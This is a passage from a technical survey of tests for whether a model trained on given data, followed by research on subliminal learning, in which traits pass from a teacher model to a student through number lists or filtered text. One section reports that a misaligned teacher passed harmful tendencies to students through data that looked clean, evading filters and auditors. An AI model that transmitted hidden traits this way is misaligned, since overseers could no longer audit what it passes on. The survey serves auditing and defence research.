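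WikiMIA, for example, contains Wikipedia passages about events before 2017 and after the start of 2023. Checking only whether a passage mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the training passages at a false positive rate of 5%. The best published attack, which queried a model, identified 43.2%, and a blind classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets, although three of the margins were very small.

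| Evaluation dataset | Measure | Best reported attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Detected at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Detected at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two adjacent months | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
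| LAION-MI (captioned pictures) | Detected at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Detected at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Narrowing the gap in dates helps but doesn't remove the problem. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag from a computer-vision conference, because the model's release and the conference deadline both fell in March. The two sets in LAION-MI were matched so that a classifier could hardly separate them on average, but unusual captions still identified many training examples.

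If a blind classifier succeeds, the evaluation can't distinguish an attack that detects training data from one that detects differences in date and style. Maini and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob for this problem by comparing Wikipedia passages from the Pile's held-out portion with passages from after 2023. The Pythia models had trained on neither set, yet the attack reached an AUC of 0.7, as if the older passages had been training data. When both sets came from the same period and only one was training data, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

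Dataset inference can fail in the same way, even with text by a single author. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts from one blog and fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them. They then used the 2024 method to test other posts by the same author, with further unused posts as the held-out set. The method wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the tested posts in all five variants, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A text classifier could separate the tested posts from the held-out posts only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59.

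Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in topic between posts. The t-test also treats passages from the same post as independent, which may exaggerate the evidence. An author who picks the held-out text could deliberately create a false positive.

### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed ranking randomly chosen canaries, go further and argue that no test on ordinary data can have a known false positive rate for a commercial model. The rate is a probability over possible training runs:

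false positive rate = P(test flags the data | model trained on everything except the data)

Outsiders can't measure the probability that a test would wrongly flag the disputed text, because they have no models trained without that text. Running the test on other texts with the one available model measures a different probability.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose a model trained without the disputed article has a loss of 0 on it in half of all training runs and 1 in the rest. Its loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A tester who flags losses below 0.5 would find no false positives among the other articles, but would wrongly flag the disputed article in half of all runs. The case is contrived, but an outsider with only one model can't rule it out.

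A tester could match the comparison texts more closely by using articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This works only for articles published around the cutoff, and the stated date may be wrong. The test may also miss real use if the developer collected a newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff and never trained on the latest ones.

An author's unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison for the published text, even though they cover the same subject and date from about the same time. The published version is usually more polished, and publication changes what other people write, as with the reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. To compare "Harry Potter" fairly with an invented name, researchers would have to replace "Harry Potter" with that name everywhere on the web and retrain the model.

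This argument rules out a guaranteed error rate, but if a test works on many open models, a positive result on a closed one is still some reason for suspicion. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the models and datasets are, which the outsider usually can't establish and the developer can dispute. The argument doesn't apply to researchers who control the training, since they can train the missing comparison models themselves.

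### The canary rank test

An owner can avoid this problem by making a random choice before publication, as in the photographer's test with 1,000 designs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit identifier to each article. Let X be the set of possible identifiers, so |X| is one billion, and suppose the publisher draws 456-844-200. Later, the tester ranks the identifiers in X by the model's loss, from lowest to highest. If 456-844-200 is among the first *k*, the tester concludes that the model trained on it.

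The false positive rate of this test is at most *k*/|X|. To prove it, assume that the developer did not train on the identifier and that the publisher's choice affected nothing else in the training data. The model would then have been the same whichever identifier the publisher drew. Take any such model, *f*. It ranks the billion identifiers in some order, and at most *k* of them can be in the first *k* places. The published identifier *x* is equally likely to be any of the billion, so its chance of being among those *k* is at most *k*/|X|. The same limit holds for every possible model, so it also holds for the average over all training runs:

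false positive rate = E_*f*[P_*x*(rank of *x* ≤ *k* | *f*)] ≤ *k*/|X|

For a false positive rate of 1%, the published identifier has to be among the 10 million with the lowest loss, and for 0.1%, among the lowest million. If it has the lowest loss of all, the false positive rate is at most one in a billion. The tester can use a random sample instead of computing a billion losses. If the published identifier has a lower loss than 9,999 others drawn at random, the p-value is 1 in 10,000.

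The proof also holds for a model that has a very low loss on one identifier it never trained on, because this misleads the tester only if the publisher happened to draw that identifier.

A character's name would break the assumption that the choice affected nothing else, because readers repeat names. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is unlikely to attract comment, but someone might still copy the whole page, including its code. A positive result would then show that the string had reached the training data, but not which website it came from.

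The bound limits false accusations but does not ensure that the test detects real use. A developer may strip out hidden text, and a model may learn almost nothing from a string that appears once. Pooling results across articles can help here too. Suppose each article has its own random identifier. If the model was not trained on the articles, each identifier's percentile rank is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 29. The average rank over 1,000 articles would have a standard deviation of only 0.9, so an average of 47 would be about 3.3 standard deviations below 50, with a p-value near 0.0005. This pooled test is a form of dataset inference, and the comparison is fair because the publisher drew the identifiers at random.

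Watermarks qualify for the same reason. The owner draws the key or direction at random, so a model that never trained on the marked data would favour it only by chance.

### Verbatim recall as proof of use

Long verbatim recall requires no preparation by the owner. Zhang and colleagues treat it as another ranking test, in which the model has to pick the disputed text from all the plausible ways to continue a prompt. If those continuations were equally likely beforehand, then roughly:

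false positive rate ≤ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

If each of 50 tokens had only two plausible choices, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. Even after a million different prompts, the probability of producing the disputed continuation by chance would be about one in a billion.

This bound is less rigorous than the one for canaries, because real continuations are not equally likely and nobody can count them exactly. It still explains why some examples are more convincing than others. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" correctly, or repeats a string from its prompt, is unconvincing because there were few plausible alternatives. ChatGPT continued the opening of a *New York Times* report on American troops in Afghanistan with the next several lines, which is more convincing because the article could plausibly have continued in a vast number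 of ways.

A model's ability to summarize a book is much weaker evidence that it trained on the book than verbatim recall is. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia. Verbatim recall can also come from quotations on other pages, as it did when Phi 4 continued passages from a book it had not trained on. Because models can't reproduce most of their training text, a failed attempt to extract a text doesn't show that the developer didn't train on it.

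### Generating the held-out text

Several later methods try to make tests on ordinary data more reliable. For authors without suitable drafts, Zhao and colleagues generate the held-out text. They cut the author's work into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a Llama 3 model on some of them. The model then writes new endings for the rest. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated ones form the held-out set, so each pair of endings follows the same opening words. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of 0.52. When GPT-4 paraphrased the text instead, the AUC was 0.99.

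To correct for the remaining difference, the team trains two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses membership scores from the suspect model. The team then uses a t-test to check whether the second classifier does better, as it should if the suspect model was trained on the real endings.

On the blog, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it had not. On 16 subsets of the Pile, all the p-values for training data were below 0.05, and nine were below 0.001. For data the model had not trained on, none was below 0.05, but four were between 0.06 and 0.09. The 2024 study's cutoff of 0.1 would have wrongly identified those four as training data.

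The method removes the need for unpublished text and greatly reduces the difference in style. Its correction works only if the text classifier detects every difference that the suspect model's scores reflect. The classifier is a small two-layer network, so it might miss differences that a large language model can detect. The method also doesn't address the effects of publication. If other websites quote the author's real sentences, the model may assign them a higher probability than generated ones without having trained on the author's own pages.

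### Fine-tuning the suspect model

Dataset inference needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CatShift, which needs only the text a model writes and permission to fine-tune the model. The idea is that fine-tuning changes a model's completions more if the model had already trained on the same data. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the dataset, then measures how much its completions change for the rest. The tester does the same with data the model never trained on and compares the two sets of changes.

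On the 22 subsets of the Pile, CatShift had an AUC of 0.979 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, compared with 0.789 for the 2024 method. At a p-value cutoff of 0.1, it detected 15 of the 22 training subsets with no false positives. Xiong and colleagues also report a detection rate of about 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, but only with a cutoff above 0.1. A tester with a single disputed dataset would not know where to set that cutoff.

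The Pile results come from training and held-out text of the same kind, which is the right way to check the method. The test on GPT-3.5, a commercial model, is less convincing. It gave a p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for books believed to be in the training data and 0.711 for newer books. Both groups of books came from BookMIA, and Das and colleagues could tell the groups apart by counting words, with an AUC of 0.914. A difference between older and newer books might therefore explain the result. CatShift solves the problem of access, for about $156 per dataset on GPT-3.5, but still depends on finding a fair comparison set.

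### Training the missing comparison models

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, address the missing models more directly. They take five open models that never trained on the disputed dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They then check whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the original models or the fine-tuned ones.

A matching answer doesn't by itself show that a model trained on a dataset. After fine-tuning on a public set of questions and answers, GPT-3.5 answered "What is a verb?" with nearly the same examples as the dataset, including a dog on a bicycle ride. But in one category of 1,506 questions, 263 of its answers closely matched the dataset before fine-tuning, and 290 did afterwards. Zhou and colleagues therefore use only questions on which fine-tuning moved all five reference models much closer to the dataset's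 answers. If the suspect model resembles the fine-tuned versions on most of these questions, they conclude that it trained on the dataset.

The test classified all 160 cases correctly when the unexposed models had trained on unrelated data. A harder experiment directly checked how the test handles lookalike data. The researchers fine-tuned models on one half of a dataset and tested whether they had trained on the other half. The test wrongly flagged 5 of 100 models, which is a high error rate for an accusation. Adding more varied reference models corrected these errors, but the researchers added them after seeing which cases had failed. The test also became unreliable when a developer had used less than half of the dataset.

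Reference models let a tester compare the results of training with and without the data. But the five models only approximate the company's model, whose architecture and other training data may differ. The method also covers only datasets used for fine-tuning. To reproduce the effect of a newspaper archive in pretraining, the tester would have to pretrain the reference models with and without the archive.

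### The blind-model control

In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) designed their test to account for the blind-classifier objection. They studied models that predict missing values in tables, such as whether a bank's customer will repay a loan. The user supplies some complete rows, and the model fills in the missing values in the others without further training.

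The auditor changes the table in many ways and records how the predictions respond. For example, the auditor copies the rows to be predicted into the supplied examples but gives them wrong labels. A model that trained on the table may be less likely to predict these wrong labels. Combining such changes with different measures gives 678 numbers for each table. An outside auditor, who knows only tables the model didn't train on, checks whether the disputed table's numbers are unusual. An internal auditor can also use known training tables to train a classifier.

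As a control, the researchers repeat the whole procedure on a "blind" model that trained on none of the tables. If the test also appears to work on this model, it is detecting differences between the tables. The table below shows the AUCs. Every internal audit uses the same type of classifier.

| Model | Outside audit | Outside audit, blind model | Internal audit | Internal audit, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
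| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.652 | 0.442 | 0.994 | 0.689 |
| TabDPT | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

In the internal audit, the evidence of training is strong for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, weak for TabDPT and close to zero for the other two models. TabDPT's score of 0.695 would have looked stronger without the control. The control is imperfect because the blind model has a different design and may not respond to every difference between tables that affects the suspect model. Wahdany and colleagues found that the two models' results depended on largely different measurements, which they interpret as evidence that training leaves a distinct signal. The difference could also mean that the models are sensitive to different properties of the tables.

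An outside auditor gets a p-value by ranking the disputed table's score among those of *n* tables that the model did not train on:

p-value = (1 + number of those tables with a score at least as high) ÷ (*n* + 1)

This resembles the canary test, but the owner didn't choose the disputed table at random from the same collection. If the table is unusual for some other reason, it may rank first even if the model never trained on it.

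Detection depended more on the kind of training data than on the size of the model. Training nanoTabPFN on real tables raised the internal AUC to 0.92, whereas enlarging it from 3.7 million to 115.8 million parameters did not make its artificial training tables detectable. The signal also remained detectable with artificial tables that copied only the real tables' column distributions and correlations, so the trace doesn't depend entirely on individual rows. A model trained on a statistically similar table might therefore be hard to distinguish from one trained on the owner's.

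## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

A student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of its teacher's word choices, even though they are unrelated to the text's subject. It can also pick up the teacher's preferences, or its tendency to give harmful answers, even when no reader can find them in the text. Researchers call this subliminal learning. An auditor who reads an entire dataset may therefore still not know what a model will learn from it.

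### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 preprint, *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published their work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They put this instruction in its system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation and applies to all of it. They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Finally, they fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.

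This student chose owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not change this way. The researchers got similar results with other animals and with trees. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) ran the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the transfer succeeded 60% of the time. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers before fine-tuning and in 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher. After training on numbers from an ordinary teacher, the rate was 2.9%.

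Harmful traits can also pass to a student. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher. They had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only answers that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers didn't. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

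Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked could reliably find the traits in the data, though the filters might still have missed some hint of them. Comparing different student models gives better evidence against such a hint. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the lists carried a hidden but general meaning, a different model should have learned it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only different models that passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

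Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs, on pictures that contain no digits, yet it learns to classify digits too. Li and colleagues ran a version with random noise as the pictures. Their student reached 75.2% accuracy, while a student with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about the level of guessing.

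### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input.

A first-order expansion shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and **d** the small change that produced the teacher, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + **d**. For any input, let J be the matrix of slopes that gives how fast each output changes with each weight. Then:

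teacher's output − student's output ≈ J**d**

If the student takes one gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by:

student's change ≈ η JᵀJ**d**

The dot product of the two changes measures how far they point the same way:

**d** · (student's change) ≈ η ‖J**d**‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. If **d** was one small gradient step on some loss, such as a loss that falls when the model praises owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

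For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls equals *a*, and its output on a list of numbers equals 3*a* + *b*. The teacher has *a* = 0.1, so its output on the numbers is 0.3, while the student's is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of training the student to match the teacher's output raises the student's *a* by 0.1 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.09, close to the teacher's 0.1. If the output on the numbers depended only on *b*, the two outputs would already match and the preference would not transfer.

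The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. The gap between their outputs would then come mostly from their unrelated weights, and there is no particular reason to expect that closing it would move the student along **d**.

The theorem explains why the base model matters, but it covers only one small training step and sets no minimum on how much transfers. It does not distinguish between traits, although in practice preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. It also doesn't apply directly to the owl experiment, where the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt, so **d** was zero.

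### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of each list of numbers the teacher might write. Suppose the log-probability of a list that the teacher writes is on average 0.001 higher with the instruction than without it. A single list is almost no evidence of the instruction, but over 10,000 lists the difference adds up to 10, making the whole dataset e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable with the instruction as without it. The student may therefore have plenty of evidence to learn from. The proposed mechanisms differ in where in the lists this evidence lies and how learning from it makes the student like owls.

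Zur and colleagues proposed that some pairs of tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but computes their scores from only a few thousand activations, so it can't adjust every score independently. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, an instruction to love owls makes the teacher write "087" slightly more often. The student learns to do the same, which also makes "owl" more probable.

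The researchers tested this without fine-tuning. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning, and the two methods succeeded and failed on many of the same animals. In the original training data, the numbers entangled with an animal also usually appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the others.

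Entangled numbers are usually improbable, so the researchers tried removing every token with a probability below 5% when generating the data. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%, so improbable tokens carry only part of the signal.

The word "entangled" can also cover several relationships. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) lists four: an animal and a number may rise and fall together in the outputs, they may have similar vectors in the output layer, the animal may be decodable from the activations, or those activations may control the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Models are also difficult to compare because some represent a number as one token and others as several.

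*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses a more controlled experiment to isolate the role of the output layer, which has a row of weights for each token. The researchers gave a teacher a favourite digit, distilled a student from it, and then replaced the student's row for that digit with rows they chose, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Rows without entanglement transmitted none of the preference. Across 27 rows, the rise in the digit's score increased with a measure of entanglement calculated in advance, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is good evidence that entanglement can carry a trait, although a preference for a digit is much more closely related to a list of numbers than a preference for an owl is.

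Schrodi and colleagues offered another account, based on divergence tokens, which are the rare places where teachers with different preferences would write different next numbers. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the main evidence is that excluding these tokens from the training loss eliminates the effect. Schrodi and colleagues also found that subliminal learning continued when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait, so entanglement between individual tokens can't be the whole explanation.

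Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning to write "574" in place of "384" makes a student like owls.

### A direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a single steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, changes its behaviour in a particular way. To find the teacher's vector, they averaged its activations on many prompts with and without the instruction to love an animal, and took the difference:

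**v**(teacher) = average activations with the instruction − average activations with a neutral prompt

The student's vector was the fine-tuned student's activations minus the original model's. It became closely aligned with the teacher's vector as training went on. For a student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity between its vector and the teacher's stayed at about 0.1.

Both vectors affect behaviour. When the team removed the teacher's vector as it wrote the numbers but kept the instruction, the numbers no longer passed on the trait. When they removed the instruction and added the vector, the numbers did pass it on. In the student, undoing the change along its vector removed more than half of the preference, and adding the vector to the original model produced the preference without any fine-tuning. The vector did not reproduce the whole effect in Qwen, so Blank and colleagues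 don't claim that it fully explains the effect.

This account suggests how data can carry a trait it has no apparent connection to. Adding the owl vector to a model makes it talk about owls, but also changes the numbers it writes in ways that have nothing to do with owls. A student can learn the vector from those numbers alone, and the vector then makes the student talk about owls when asked about animals. The researchers found that students also learned random steering vectors, which had no recognisable effect on what they said.

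It also offers answers to both questions the theorem left open. A model with a prompt behaves roughly like a model with a fixed vector added to its activations. Adding that vector is equivalent to changing a constant term in one of the model's layers, so a prompted teacher can resemble a teacher with slightly different weights. And if a prompt has no good steering vector, the trait shouldn't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering failed to produce any preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Across all the animals, the rank correlation between the effect of steering and the amount of transfer was 0.75. Steering did produce a preference for peacocks, which did not transfer after two passes of training but did after ten.

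Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one base model to another. Steering Qwen with its own vectors made it better at predicting the numbers from Qwen teachers, while steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the same numbers.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, put a known steering vector into the teacher instead of giving it an instruction, so they knew what to look for in the student. The student's activations moved along that vector, mainly at the layers where they had steered the teacher. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead, the student generally moved the other way. They then froze the original model and trained only one added vector to predict the teacher's numbers, and the result was similar to the original steering vector. The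 numbers contain quite precise information about the teacher's activations, although a reader can't find it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* recovered a written prompt about loving owls from data that an owl-loving teacher had produced.

Recovering the vector usually takes tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats this as a noisy inverse problem, which means inferring a cause from imperfect measurements. Sampling errors that are barely noticeable in a single gradient can dominate the vector after many steps. Rescaling each direction by how sensitive the model's predictions are to it brought the recovered vector substantially closer to the teacher's.

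The trait also leaves a consistent mark on the weights. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, reproduced subliminal learning on seven new tasks and compared the weight changes from datasets that a single teacher had written. They reasoned that the trait should contribute about equally to every change, while useful skills should contribute more to some than to others. Their estimate of the trait's direction is:

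trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average weight change

Here S measures how much the weight changes vary between datasets. Suppose the trait's contribution averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's contribution averages 5 with a variance of 5. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill. When the researchers amplified the estimated direction, the student began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers, which revealed the trait to someone who didn't know it in advance. The method always returns some direction, so a tester has to check whether it corresponds to a trait.

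### The kernel account

Li and colleagues extended the first-order argument to find out which inputs and outputs transmit a trait best. In the MNIST experiment, let W_z and W_h be the weights that turn the last hidden layer into the digit scores and the extra outputs. Let K measure how similar the hidden layer's gradients are for a picture of a digit and a picture of noise, much like the K in Ren's formula. If the teacher and the student each take one step from the same starting weights, then:

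change in the student's digit scores ≈ η η_T × MMᵀ × (−**g**), where M = W_z K W_hᵀ

Here η is the student's learning rate, η_T is the teacher's, and **g** is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit scores. Multiplying a vector by MMᵀ never turns it by more than 90 degrees, so the student's scores can't move against the direction that improved the teacher, even though the student has never trained on a digit.

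Li and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on small networks. The digit scores and extra outputs have separate final weights, so the trait can pass only through the layers they share. Accuracy stayed at 8.4% when the researchers froze the shared layers and reached 73.1% when they trained only those layers. With few extra outputs, M has a low rank and little can pass through it. Accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs went from one towards ten, then levelled off. K should also be larger for inputs that activate the network in varied ways, and noise did work better than real pictures of digits.

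Over many steps, the formula gains other terms, which can be larger than MMᵀ. Li and colleagues argue that these behave like noise and average out. They didn't prove this, but they found that the student's steps usually pointed in the right direction if it started with the same weights as the teacher, and showed no such tendency if it didn't.

The theory is harder to apply to language models. The researchers varied what they asked a cat-loving teacher to write. A student trained on its random numbers preferred cats in 90.8% of answers, compared with 63.1% for gibberish and 34.3% for answers to medical questions. The researchers had predicted this order. But medical answers differ from lists of numbers in length and in how much freedom they give the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that K caused the difference. The derivation also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas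 this teacher was only prompted to love cats.

One of their results also supports the steering-vector account. They trained students to match the teacher's activations directly, using only a few randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,584. Students trained on two to five dimensions showed a cat preference of 50 to 63%, compared with about 6% for those trained on one. A signal that can be learned from so few dimensions must be simple and spread widely over the activations.

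### Comparing the mechanisms

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several of these explanations on the same data. They trained students on numbers from teachers that each had one of 30 favourite colours, then measured how much the log-probability of every colour rose in each student. They did the same for cities, animals and trees, which gave 900 pairs of a teacher's trait and a student's answer for each category.

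Students often moved towards something related to the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the student's log-probability for "green" more than for "emerald". Across 30 experimental conditions with 30 teachers each, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 75% of cases. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss much of what the student learned.

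The table shows how strongly four measures correlated with the transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. A value of 1 would mean the measure predicted the transfer perfectly.

| Measure | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How similarly two traits shift the teacher's number probabilities | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| How much the entangled numbers reveal about the teacher's trait | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
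| Shift in number probabilities, weighted by entanglement | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Effect of steering with the teacher's prompt vector | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The steering vector predicted transfer best in all four categories, but it left most of the variation unexplained in the three categories other than colours. The entanglement measures predicted very little. The measures based on number probabilities use only the first number after each prompt, so they would miss a signal in the order or combination of numbers.

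More than one of these mechanisms can operate at once. A student can learn a steering vector from the teacher's numbers only if the vector changes some of them, and it will change them most where the teacher was nearly undecided, which is where divergence tokens occur. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* studied a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference transferred in seven of the eight models tested, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the paper found signs of all three mechanisms: masking the divergence tokens reduced the shift to a quarter of its size, entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly, and the bias lay along one direction in the late layers.

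### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to a few directions per weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. They reported that transfer required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and did not occur with plain gradient descent.

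Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the prompt. The table shows how often a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, at rank 32. "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" stand for short system prompts that give the model that name.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with "Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
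| No system prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The figures are best compared within a column, because the test prompt seems to change how often the model mentions wolves. In each column, the figure is highest where the two prompts match, though the difference is small without a system prompt. The team then switched the LoRA update on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, which restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except at that word produced very little effect. The student's preference apparently depended on a piece of text present in both training and testing.

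Morgulis and Hewitt showed that LoRA is not essential. Traits from a steered teacher transferred under full fine-tuning and, after a search for suitable settings, under plain gradient descent. They also transferred to Llama and Phi models, which had shown little or no effect with prompted teachers. But a steered teacher may produce a stronger signal, so these results left open what happens in the original experiment.

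Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, returned to the original experiment in November and traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but in their setup lower ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks and instead fell steadily as rank rose. When the student was trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, it named cats as its favourite in 87% of answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning.

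The proposed explanation for the trend is regularization, which means any restriction on how freely a model can fit its training data, such as a low rank. If low rank increases transfer for this reason, other restrictions should too, and they did. At rank 256 with 10,000 lists, the student barely acquired the preference, but adding a penalty on large weight changes raised transfer to about the level of rank 8 or higher.

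Training on more different lists also strengthened the effect. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Higher-rank students acquired less of the preference from forty passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800. The researchers suggest that a student can memorize a small set of lists, but that with a large set it is simpler to learn the general tendency behind them. Under plain gradient descent, with the same number of steps, a rank-8 student acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 repeated ones.

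Transfer therefore requires neither LoRA nor Adam. But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherent text, so the 87% result shows what is possible, not what a typical training run would produce. They also tested students with the same default prompt used in training, so their results do not test the finding about matching prompts. Low ranks may not always be best. In the MNIST experiment, transfer peaked at ranks between 8 and 64, and the researchers suspect that complex traits need a higher rank than a favourite animal does.

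The choice of test can also hide a trait. In an earlier post by Feng, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …* (2026), a student's sampled answers showed no preference for cats during the first thousand steps of full fine-tuning, then changed suddenly. The probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly all along, but the sampling method never picks very improbable words, so an auditor with access to the probabilities could have detected the trait much earlier. The same data can be almost harmless in one training run and pass on a strong preference in another, so an auditor can't declare a dataset safe without knowing how a developer will use it.

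### Phantom transfer

Two related effects can cross from one base model to another. One is phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026. Feng and colleagues describe how it works. A teacher model with a preference for a subject, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. Filters remove every answer that mentions the subject, and a language model told which preference to look for then removes answers with even subtle signs of it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, including some whose base model differs from the teacher's.

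According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that the filtered answers keep slight traces of the preference, and that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the answers. Any capable model can learn the meaning of such traces, and two follow-up studies attribute the transfer between models to them. This transfer therefore may not be a counterexample to the rule that subliminal learning needs a shared base model.

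Phantom transfer therefore probably happens at least partly because filters miss readable traces of the trait, whereas no one has found such traces in the lists of numbers. The two cases are not completely distinct, because Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer from one base model to another with numbers alone. Neither the theorem nor the steering-vector account explains this.

### Selecting existing preference pairs

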